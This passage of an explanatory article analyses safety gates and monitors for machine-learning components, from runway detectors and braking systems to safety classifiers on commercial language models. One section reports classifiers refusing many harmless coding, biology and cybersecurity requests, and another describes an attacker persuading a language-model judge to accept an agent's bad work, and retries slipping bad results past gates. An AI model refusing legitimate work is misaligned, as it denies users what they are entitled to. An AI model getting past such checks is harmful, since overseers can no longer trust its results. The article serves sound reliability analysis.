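- The two probabilities must be credible, and doubts about one may be connected with doubts about the other.

The last condition brings the covariance back in another form. An assessor might think there is an even chance that the engineers misunderstood the hazards. If they did, the complex channel fails on 0.18% of demands and the simple one has a 1.8% chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, the figures are 0.02% and 0.2%. The averages are 0.1% and 1%, which multiply to one in 100,000, but the average of the two products is about 1.6 in 100,000. Two follow-up papers deal with this kind of uncertainty: Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues' *Modelling the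 probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, which considers a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

Letting either channel shut the system down also increases unnecessary shutdowns. Littlewood and Rushby analyse these shutdowns separately, and extend the argument to aircraft, where a simple monitor watches a complex system and starts a recovery if it detects a problem.

A machine learning model could take the complex role, but it is hard to imagine one in the simple role. The same reasoning favours the Simplex family of designs, because their fallback controllers are simple. The laser detector in Perception Simplex could be perfect at finding obstacles tall enough to be covered by its guarantee, but the safety claim would then have to exclude shorter ones.

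### Several gates in a row

Gates can be redundant as well. If any gate in a series can refuse a prediction, an error has to pass all of them, but so does every good prediction. Three independent gates that each refuse 5% of good predictions together refuse 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of them, and ten such gates would refuse 40%.

The designer can require more than one refusal instead. Suppose each of the three gates also catches 60% of errors, again independently:

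| Rule for refusing | Errors caught | Good predictions refused |
|---|---|---|
| One gate alone | 60% | 5% |
| Any of three | 93.6% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 64.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.01% |

Refusing a prediction only when at least two of three gates reject it catches slightly more errors than one gate alone and refuses far fewer good predictions. Refusing when any gate rejects it catches the most errors, but may refuse too many good predictions if the fallback is a person or an emergency stop. To keep the total at 5% of good predictions under that rule, each gate could reject only about 1.7% of them, and would probably catch fewer errors as a result.

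Real gates are seldom independent. If all three refuse the same good predictions, the "any of three" rule refuses only 5% of good predictions, but if their refusals never overlap, it refuses 15%. The ideal gates would catch different errors while refusing the same good predictions. Two gates that both rely on the model's confidence will probably make many of the same refusals, so the second catches few additional errors and refuses few additional good predictions.

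*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the rule to AI agents whose work has to pass a check before it counts as finished. It adds a language model as a second judge after a fixed, rule-based gate, and requires both to accept. However unreliable the second judge is, it can't increase the number of bad results accepted, because it can only turn an acceptance into a refusal. An attacker who persuades the language model to accept bad work still has to get past the fixed gate.

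This holds for each result separately, but retries complicate it. If the new judge refuses a good result, the agent may try again and produce a bad one that passes both checks. A pair of gates that wrongly accepts 10% of bad results will accept at least one of three independent bad attempts 27% of the time. Engineers should therefore limit retries and measure errors over the whole task.

### What should differ between the channels?

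Engineers can give channels different data, sensors, algorithms or development teams. Each choice leaves some common causes of failure in place:

| What differs | Example | What the channels may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Two models learn from streets in different cities | Rare events missing from both collections |
| Sensor | One channel uses a camera, the other radar | Faulty software that combines their readings |
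| Algorithm | One channel is a neural network, the other a geometric method | A blinded camera that supplies both |
| Team | Two groups write programs separately | A wrong specification, or a common misconception |

Having different teams build the channels seems to give only weak protection on its own, since the students at two distant universities made many of the same mistakes. Results for image classifiers suggest that using different network designs doesn't help much either when the networks learn from similar pictures. A larger difference in method, such as using geometry instead of learning, is more promising because it changes which inputs are hard.

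Using different sensors has a clearer physical justification. Littlewood and Rushby note that nuclear protection systems often measure different quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, so a fault in one type of instrument doesn't affect every channel. But the processing after the sensor also needs attention. They trace a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in the measured angle between the wing and the airflow. That software had no diverse backup, although other parts of the flight control system did.

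Training the channels on separate data might help if the data covers different conditions, but two random halves of one collection would have the same gaps. Test data can also make channels more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes programs more reliable but may make them less diverse. If two teams fix every fault that the same tests reveal, only the faults those tests miss will remain, and these may be the same in both programs.

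Extra programs are now much cheaper to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started using language models to write many versions from one specification. Versions from the same language model may reflect the same misconceptions, much as the students' programs did. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise acknowledge that separating their gate from the agent it checks doesn't show that the two make different errors, especially when language models write both.

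Whatever kind of diversity engineers choose, they should measure how often the channels fail together, because a more accurate second channel may leave more errors undetected. Suppose the main channel is wrong on 1% of inputs. One candidate for the second channel is also wrong on 1% but shares a fifth of the main channel's errors, so both fail on 0.2% of inputs. Another is wrong on 3%, independently of the main channel, so both fail on only 0.03%. If the system refuses whenever the channels disagree, the less accurate candidate lets fewer wrong outputs through but raises the refusal rate from 1.6% to 3.9%. It is the better choice only if the fallback can handle the extra refusals.

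## How many errors do gatekeepers catch, and what do they cost?

In published tests, gates catch from nearly all of a model's errors to almost none. SPROUT, for example, refused every wrong prediction by one classifier but only half of those by another. The number of correct predictions that gates refuse varies just as widely. When errors are rare, most of the predictions that even an accurate gate refuses are correct.

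### Three gates for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested different kinds of gate on the same runway detector and scored them with the same measures. A landing aircraft would use the detected runway to work out its own position.

The images came from LARD, a public collection that includes artificial runway images made with Google Earth Studio. The researchers kept only the 7,868 of 12,212 training images in which the aircraft was inside the "landing cone", the range of positions and angles for a normal approach. They trained the detector on 6,410 of these images, covering 22 runways, and used the other 1,458, covering five different runways, for validation. Images of the same runway are so similar that putting them in both sets would make the detector look better than it is. The test set had 2,212 artificial images of 79 new runways, with one runway per image.

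The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small network designed for speed. The gates worked in series:

1. The position gate checks whether the aircraft is inside the landing cone. For example, it must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 4 degrees to either side. In service, satellite navigation and motion sensors would supply this data.
2. The image-statistics gate measures brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the amount of edges. It refuses an image if any of these is at an extreme that was rare in training.
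3. The detector looks for the runway.
4. The model-internals gate refuses the prediction if numbers from the detector's last layer before the output fall outside boxes drawn around those from its correct detections in training.

The position and image-statistics gates come first because they don't need the detector's output. The position gate covers only part of the system's stated conditions. Those conditions also require daylight and good weather, but the image data has no weather records.

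In the table, the last two columns are arithmetic from the published figures.

| Gates | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Model internals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
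| Position and image statistics | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 65.1% | 19.5% |
| Position and model internals | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 72.3% | 17.6% |
| Image statistics and model internals | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 72.7% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Using all three gates reduces the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%, mostly because the system uses fewer images. The gates accept 59.2% of images, and 17.7% of the accepted predictions are wrong, so these predictions are barely more reliable than the detector's without gates. Refusing the same number of images at random would have reduced the residual hazard to about 12.0%.

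The refusals of the separate gates show the same thing. The detector was wrong on only about 22% of the images that the position gate refused, and the image-statistics gate did no better. With random refusals, the figure would have been 20.2%, and with only a few hundred refusals per gate, the difference could easily be luck. The model-internals gate did clearly better, at 38%.

The detector was nearly as accurate outside the landing cone as inside it, although all its training images came from inside. The position gate therefore hardly separated right predictions from wrong ones in this test, though there may still be good reasons to enforce the stated conditions. Adding the image-statistics gate to the other two helped even less, refusing another 13% of the images while leaving the share of errors among the accepted ones essentially unchanged.

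For pairs of gates, the combined safety gain is roughly the sum of the separate gains. For all three gates, the combined gain is 9.7% and the sum is 12.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the gates complement each other, because the combined gain nearly matches the sum. But gates that refused images at random would overlap about as little, so a small overlap doesn't show that each gate detects a different kind of error.

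If 17.7% of the gated detector's accepted predictions are wrong, refusing them all is better whenever an error is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a refusal. Misjudging the runway's position is probably much worse for an aircraft than having its crew land without the detector. The researchers say the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use.

The experiment was mainly meant to illustrate the paper's way of classifying gates, and a better detector or better gates could give very different results. It also evaluated each image separately, while a real aircraft could compare many images during one approach. The paper reports that the detector found 78.1% of the runways, so at least 21.9% of the images should be wrong, but the reported figure is 20.2%. The two figures may come from different settings.

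### Fog, blur and noise

In a further experiment, the researchers altered the test images with brightness changes, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The position gate can't detect such changes, so they tested only the other two. The table shows four of the fifteen results, with the refusal rates added up from the published figures:

| Change to the image | Detector wrong | Image statistics: refused | Image statistics: wrong and accepted | Model internals: refused | Model internals: wrong and accepted |
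|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 17.0% | 21.3% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 17.0% | 32.6% |
| Medium out-of-focus blur | 42.1% | 100% | 0% | 21.0% | 32.7% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0% | 13.2% | 76.9% |

The image-statistics gate reduced the residual hazard to zero in six of the fifteen cases. In five of these it refused every image, and in the sixth 99.8%. This may be the right response to strong noise, where the detector is nearly always wrong. But in strong fog the detector was still right about 71% of the images, and the gate refused almost all of those too.

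Dario and colleagues accept high refusal rates for abnormal images because such images are rare. That seems reasonable for a faulty camera. Fog can last all day at an airport, but the system's stated conditions exclude it, so refusing foggy images enforces a limit that the position gate can't check.

Frosted-glass blur is more worrying. Medium blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the image-statistics gate refused 19.4% of the images, about as many as without blur, so it apparently didn't react to the blur at all. Only 31% of its refusals were justified, which is worse than the 38.6% random refusals would have achieved.

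The model-internals gate, the best of the three on ordinary images, did worst on strong noise. The published figures imply that it refused 46% of the correct predictions and only 6% of the wrong ones. This may be because the gate checks the numbers behind each detection, and if noise keeps the detector from finding any runway, there may be nothing to check. Testing the gate only on clean images would not have revealed this weakness.

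### When errors are rare

The runway detector was wrong on one image in five. Models in service are often wrong much less often, which changes what a refusal means. Suppose a model makes a million predictions, 0.1% of them wrong, and a gate catches 90% of errors and refuses 2% of good predictions. The second column repeats the calculation for a model that makes a tenth as many errors:

| | 0.1% wrong | 0.01% wrong |
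|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong and refused | 900 | 90 |
| Wrong and accepted | 100 | 10 |
| Right and refused | 19,980 | 19,998 |
| Refusals that are justified | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Needless refusals for each error caught | 22 | 222 |

In general, if *e* is the model's error rate, *r* is the share of errors that the gate catches and *f* is the share of good predictions it refuses, then

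share of refusals that are justified = *e* × *r* / (*e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

When *e* is small, the result depends mostly on how *e* compares with *f*. Catching 100% of errors instead of 90% would raise the first column's 4.3% only to 4.8%, while lowering *f* from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 31%.

In the first column, the gate still cuts the error rate among accepted predictions from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,800, and it discards only about 2% of all predictions. Whether it is worth using depends on how bad a refusal is compared with an error. Suppose an error does 100 times as much harm as a refusal. If each refusal counts as one unit of harm, the gate lowers the total from 100,000 to 30,880 with the first model. With the better model, it raises the total from 10,000 to 21,088, because it refuses about as many predictions but has few errors left to catch. The engineers would have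 to make the gate more lenient or remove it.

With a false-refusal rate of 2%, this gate would needlessly refuse about 720 predictions an hour from a camera system that makes ten a second. Many of those would be consecutive frames of the same scene, so there would be fewer separate incidents, but still far too many for a car that brakes at each one.

### A better model can weaken the gate

The calculation assumes that the gate also catches 90% of the better model's errors. It may catch a smaller share, because training might remove mainly the errors that the gate would have caught.

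Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor without machine learning used laser measurements to trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips, which covered 150 starting points at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination.

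They first recorded each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the trip with the monitor on, but let it brake only during the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented.

The table compares the second and fifth versions of the network, the two that crashed least by themselves:

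| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version alone crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. The fifth version's mistakes were more often of a kind that the monitor couldn't correct. The same reversal appears at all four traffic levels, although in normal traffic the difference is small enough to be chance.

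A team that measured the coverage once and then kept improving the network would therefore have become overconfident. If Terrosi and colleagues had combined the fifth version's crash rate with the second version's coverage, they would have estimated an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, when the actual rate was 0.174.

A small loss of coverage can cancel an improvement in the model if coverage was high to begin with. Suppose a new model makes half as many errors as the old one. If the gate used to miss 10% of errors, the system becomes less safe once the gate misses more than 20%, but if it used to miss 1%, the limit is 2%. If the new model makes fewer errors than the gate used to let through, the system can't become less safe, even if the gate catches none of them.

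Even the best version of the simulated car, without the monitor, crashed about every 3.4 kilometres in normal traffic. The researchers don't expect their numbers to apply to real vehicles, and they say the experiment can't show whether such reversals are common. It does show that they can happen, so engineers should test the gate and the model together whenever the model changes.

The simulation also left out the harm that false alarms can do. In normal traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in about 0.6% of simulation steps for the fifth version. At ten steps a second, that averages one every 17 seconds, though many probably came in bursts. In a real car, braking at each false alarm could cause rear-end collisions.

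### Needless braking on real roads

Investigations by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) give some idea of how harmful needless braking is. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns Daimler trucks whose emergency brakes sometimes activated with no apparent obstacle ahead. These brakes resemble a gate in that they override the driver. The agency counted 347 reports of possible false braking in an estimated 250,000 trucks. Of these reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. In October 2025, the agency upgraded the investigation to study the problem further.

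Daimler said that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by about 5 mph. But a gate whose refusals can cause crashes adds a hazard that engineers leave out of the residual hazard if they count only the model's errors. The system's design also seems to matter, because a different braking system fitted to the same truck models in the same years had a much lower rate of complaints.

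NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation of "phantom braking" in 695,000 Teslas. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The problem was in the cruise control and automated driving functions, not the emergency brake, so it resembles a false detection that no gate stopped and isn't an example of a gate refusing too often.

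NHTSA counted 25,900 reports and found no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which a passenger in a driverless car could not do. Some of the data coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to reduce the problem, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

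We can't work out from either investigation how often a vehicle brakes needlessly per kilometre, because drivers report only some incidents and the distance driven isn't known. Complaints about Tesla also rose around recalls and news coverage, so they partly reflect publicity. The trucks' higher share of crashes may also reflect what gets reported, since a driver is more likely to report false braking that caused a crash. The trucks' brakes probably do more good than harm, but these figures can't show that because they don't include the crashes the brakes prevented.

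### False refusals in commercial AI services

Companies that sell access to large language models use gates to block dangerous requests. These gates check whether a request could lead to harm, not whether the model's answer is correct, so a false refusal occurs when they block a harmless request.

In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that check for dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" much larger than for any earlier model. The reasoning is the same as for the low threshold at the railway crossing. A new classifier at the end of June blocked even more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging.

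Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes passing biology and cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user can still get an answer. The user then loses less from a refusal, and the size of the loss depends on how much worse the older model is at the task.

Outside testers found that the gate intervened often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. Vals AI, a testing company, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These results don't show how often the gate refuses ordinary customers, who may rarely ask about biology or cybersecurity.

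The refusals also made Fable 5 harder to evaluate. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Both are legitimate. The first measures what a customer gets from the whole system, and the second measures how much of the work Fable 5 did itself. Anyone scoring a pipeline with a gate has to choose how to count refusals.

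Anthropic later loosened its gatekeeper, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. False refusals can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

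An 85% reduction suggests that many of the earlier refusals were unnecessary, but it isn't a false-refusal rate. Refusals could have fallen from 20% of biology requests to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%. Judging the change would also require knowing what share of harmful requests the gate caught before and after.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar gate that sends suspicious requests to another model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI warns that the gate may mistake legitimate security work for misuse, but expects it to affect only "a very small portion of traffic". Even if that is right, the gate could disrupt much of security professionals' work. For example, if they send 1% of all requests and the gate reroutes half of those, it affects only 0.5% of traffic.

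### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the decision that someone has to make:

| Question | Useful measure |
|---|---|
| Is the whole system safe enough? | Residual hazard, plus any harm that refusals cause |
| Is it worth adding the gate? | Safety gain and availability cost, weighted by how bad errors and refusals are |
| How far can the next component trust an accepted prediction? | Share of accepted predictions that are wrong |
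| Can the fallback or the reviewers keep up? | All refusals per hour, including the busiest hour |
| Will people take a refusal seriously? | Share of refusals that are justified |
| Does the gate recognise errors at all? | Comparison with a gate that refuses equally often at random |

In the general definitions by Guerin and colleagues, safety gain measures what the gate contributes, and residual hazard measures how much danger remains compared with a system whose model is always right. A gate can have a large safety gain simply because the model is bad. In strong noise, the image-statistics gate for runways had the highest safety gain in the experiment, 81.6%, but the system produced no usable output.

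Recall and the false-positive rate are better for comparing gates across datasets, because they don't automatically change when errors become rarer. But they can still change when the kinds of errors change, as in the simulated car example. To make a decision about one system, engineers also need to convert them into events per hour or per kilometre.

All of these figures can hide differences between situations. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, criticise the common practice of estimating a single failure rate for a machine learning component from all its field data. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as every combination of rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night. They estimate a failure rate and its uncertainty for each situation, then calculate the overall rate by weighting each estimate by how often the situation occurs.

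The same method would work for gates. Suppose a gate catches 880 of 900 errors by day and 20 of 100 at night. Its recall is 90% overall but only 20% at night. If the operator moves the system to a route where half the errors happen at night, overall recall falls to about 59% without any change to the gate or the model.

Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each situation, so the estimates become less certain. Herd and colleagues treat this uncertainty as useful because it shows where engineers need more data. Ferreira and colleagues recommend a list of likely threats, which for the runway gates would have to include frosted-glass blur.

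## What must be shown before a safety case can rely on a gatekeeper?

A safety case can rely on a gatekeeper only if its developers show that the gatekeeper detects a known hazard in time, that it doesn't fail together with the model, and that the fallback is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) describe the broader idea of an assurance case, an argument from evidence that justifies claims about a system. They want each step to be deductive, so that anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion.

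### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a factory robot arm uses a camera model to find parts to pick up, and the model might mistake a worker's hand for a part. The gate is a laser scanner that refuses the model's prediction whenever something enters a zone around the arm. The fallback is to stop the arm.

| Premise | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified the hazard | Hazard analysis, accident records | Nobody considered the cleaners who work at night |
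| The gate detects it | Tests with known examples, or a proof | A dark sleeve reflects too little laser light |
| It does so in time | Measurements of the slowest response | A hand moves faster than the team assumed |
| It doesn't fail together with the model | A list of shared parts, and a count of joint failures | One computer runs both, and it freezes |
| The fallback is safe | Tests from the situations in which refusals occur | The arm stops while pressing a hand against the table |

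The argument depends on all five premises, so small doubts add up. A team that is 95% confident in each premise may be only 75% confident in the conclusion.

The detection tests have to cover the whole pipeline, because a refusal has no effect if later stages ignore it. If the factory buys its scanner, it can also use the supplier's evidence. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds on its suppliers' cases. The factory then has to check that the supplier's assumptions, such as those about lighting or people's clothing, also hold on its own floor.

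For the timing, suppose the scanner checks the zone every 40 milliseconds, needs 20 milliseconds for a verdict, and the arm takes 300 milliseconds to stop. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 72 centimetres in those 360 milliseconds. If the zone extends only 50 centimetres from the arm, the scanner could detect every hand and still not prevent an injury. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a signal, an update rate, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and a responsible authority for every condition a monitor checks. Engineers also have to specify what happens when the monitor fails, for example because its information is out of date.

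A fallback works only under certain conditions. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a mug when its planned movement becomes unsafe. The robot could put the mug down, but only if a suitable surface is within reach.

### Failing together with the model

When the gate is a learned model, independence is probably the premise that fails most often. The laser scanner shares little with the camera model, but an out-of-distribution detector that examines the same picture shares the model's camera and usually its training data. *Physical AI* warns that a shared fault in sensing, modelling or timing can defeat both the gate and the fallback.

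In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2019), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues found that two detectors improved as the image classifiers they monitored became more accurate. With the least accurate classifier, which was right 86% of the time, the detectors rated an unfamiliar picture as stranger than a familiar one about 81% of the time. With the most accurate, which was right 95% of the time, they did so 86% to 87% of the time. A gatekeeper of this kind is therefore weakest when the model makes the most errors.

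In the simulated car experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, the laser-based monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes with the better model. The evidence for a gate in a safety case therefore applies only to the model version that engineers tested it with.

### Why the gate should be simpler than the model

Engineers want a simple gate because they can't show that the model is reliable enough by itself. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, who chaired a US National Academies committee on the subject, says that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while engineers working on safety-critical systems would like about one error in a billion.

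Suppose a model is right 97% of the time, and the system may let through only one error in a billion decisions. The gate may then miss only one in 30 million of the model's errors. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need to see the gate catch about 90 million model errors without missing any. If the gate is simple, they can replace much of that testing with analysis. For a laser scanner, for example, they can calculate the smallest object its beams can't miss.

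But simple gates are also crude. The scanner can't distinguish a hand from a box, so it stops the arm for both. Bansal and colleagues call the limited performance of verifiable monitors a major bottleneck, so they let their safety layer use some of the model's outputs.

### When only another learned model can judge

Some hazards are too complicated to detect with a simple rule, such as when a shape in a picture could be a pedestrian or something the model has never seen. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that every machine learning component have its own detector for novel inputs, and explains why such a detector will never be perfect.

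A neural network learns only the features that its training task requires. If every person in the training pictures stands upright, training does little to make the network represent posture. Someone lying on the road may then produce much the same internal numbers as a familiar object, and the detector will not flag them as new. More varied training data helps, but nobody can guarantee that it varies in every way that will matter.

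Testing such a detector is also paradoxical, because once engineers have collected pictures of a novel object, they will usually want to train the model on them, and then the object is no longer novel. For testing, they can keep some novel objects out of training or deliberately vary features such as a vehicle's height and colour. The resulting error rate is valid only if the novelties they thought of resemble the ones the system will meet. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

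Detecting most unfamiliar inputs can also mean refusing many familiar ones. In Henriksson and colleagues' extended study, catching 95% of the pictures from an unfamiliar collection meant refusing between 46% and 72% of the familiar ones, depending on the classifier and the detector. The two collections shared some types of object, which made the task harder.

A learned detector can still trigger a simple fallback. In the *Connected Dependability Cage*, an anomaly monitor switches the car to a separate perception system that contains no AI. This makes the fallback easier to analyse, but the safety case still depends on the learned monitor, because the car doesn't switch if the monitor misses the anomaly.

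Engineers can gather more evidence in shadow mode, where the component runs in real vehicles but controls nothing. Herd and colleagues note that industry typically neither has nor requires complete statistical evidence for an entire system. Safety cases combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the rest. That may support a modest claim for a learned gate, such as fewer needless stops, but it can't support a claim of one missed error in 30 million.

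### SMIRK, a worked example from 2022

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code and a complete safety case for its machine learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They limited the operating conditions to a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even under these simple conditions, the safety case has 34 parts. They warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

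It works as follows:

1. The radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network checks the camera picture for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder rebuilds that part of the picture. The gate refuses the detection if the rebuilding error is too large.
4. A set of rules checks whether the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian isn't flying.
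5. If the detection passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The main safety requirement is that SMIRK brakes *if and only if* it is about to hit a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues split this into two requirements. The detector mainly handles the "if", which requires identifying pedestrians, and the gate handles the "only if", which requires rejecting false detections that don't resemble the training data.

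The two requirements conflict because SMIRK doesn't brake when the gate refuses a prediction. The gate can prevent needless braking, but it can't find a pedestrian the detector missed, and it creates a new miss whenever it refuses a correct detection. Borg and colleagues judged a missed pedestrian the more severe hazard. However, the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but has almost no chance to counteract needless emergency braking.

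The final tests used simulated people and shapes that had played no part in the development. About 158,000 pictures showed something within 80 metres of the car:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per picture, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

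The detector on its own exceeded the limit for false detections, so the safety case depends on the gate. The gate removed 307 of the 330 false detections, including every one caused by a cube or a pyramid. It also refused 2,762 correct detections, about nine for each false one it removed. That ratio would be different on a real road, because 97% of the test pictures showed a pedestrian.

The limit in the last row is uncertain because the written requirement allows 1% of sequences to have two or more misses, while the results use 3%. One of these numbers may be a mistake. If 1% is correct, the detector passed without the gate, and adding the gate made the system fail.

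Most of the refused detections were also of one of the three people in the test pictures. Of the 2,762 refusals, 2,546 were of a male construction worker, 203 of a child and 13 of a businesswoman. The training pictures included two men, but neither wore work clothes, which may be why the gate refused so many detections of the construction worker. All the refusals happened within 50 metres, where there is least time to brake. The system stayed below the 7% limit, but a gate that tends to refuse detections of road workers would be a serious problem on a real road. The pattern was visible only because Borg and colleagues measured each group separately, partly to check for fairness.

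Other results bear on the remaining premises:

- **Detection.** The tests covered only simple geometric shapes, so they don't show how the gate would treat a deer or a fallen branch. When Borg and colleagues gave the autoencoder the whole picture, it noticed nightfall and fog but not the shapes, because the background hid them. It worked better on the area around the detection. It was still unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.
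- **Timing.** The component's slowest response took 52 milliseconds, in which a car at 70 km/h travels about a metre. In 25 test drives with a pedestrian, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which barely slowed before it hit them.
- **Independence.** The gate learned from the same pictures as the detector, uses the same camera, and examines only the area that the detector selects.
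- **Fallback.** After a refusal, the human driver stays in control. That leaves the driver no worse off than in a car without SMIRK, unless the driver has come to rely on it. A driverless car would have no such fallback.

SMIRK also never reverses a refusal. This probably helps at close range, because a shape that the gate refused from farther away stays refused after the gate switches off. But if the gate wrongly refuses a pedestrian in the first picture, the system ignores that person from then on, even if every later picture looks normal.

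SMIRK never braked for a shape in the 13 test drives designed to make it do so, or in 13 randomly varied versions of those drives. That is encouraging, but 26 tests without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%.

### What the rules require

For cars, the standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as a classifier that mislabels an object. ISO 21448 was published as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. A developer has to identify the risks and, if too much risk remains, change the design, for example by adding a gate.

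Henriksson and colleagues argued in 2019 that, for self-driving cars, this process should lead to a safety requirement for a gate that detects unfamiliar inputs. The standard itself does not require one. A carmaker that reached the same conclusion would have to include a gate in its design, while another might reduce the risk by limiting where the car can drive. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance specifically for AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, including any claim that a gate makes a car safe.

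ASTM F3269 describes how to keep an aircraft system with complex functions within safe limits by monitoring it in operation. This method resembles Simplex and depends on a monitor, but a manufacturer can choose another method unless a regulator or contract requires this one.

The European regulator EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency opened them for three months of comments in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026. The proposal doesn't bind manufacturers. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft, covers one kind of gate, out-of-distribution detection, as part of the safety assessment.

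*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA's framework gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into specific evidence for a machine learning component. This leaves much of the detail to developers, who must, for example, translate "good visibility" into a threshold before a gate can enforce it as an operating limit.

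Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. It names technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. The article therefore permits a gate with a fallback but doesn't require one. It doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for those products. EASA's proposal is a response to those requirements.

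The duties have not yet begun for the systems that Article 15 covers directly. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.
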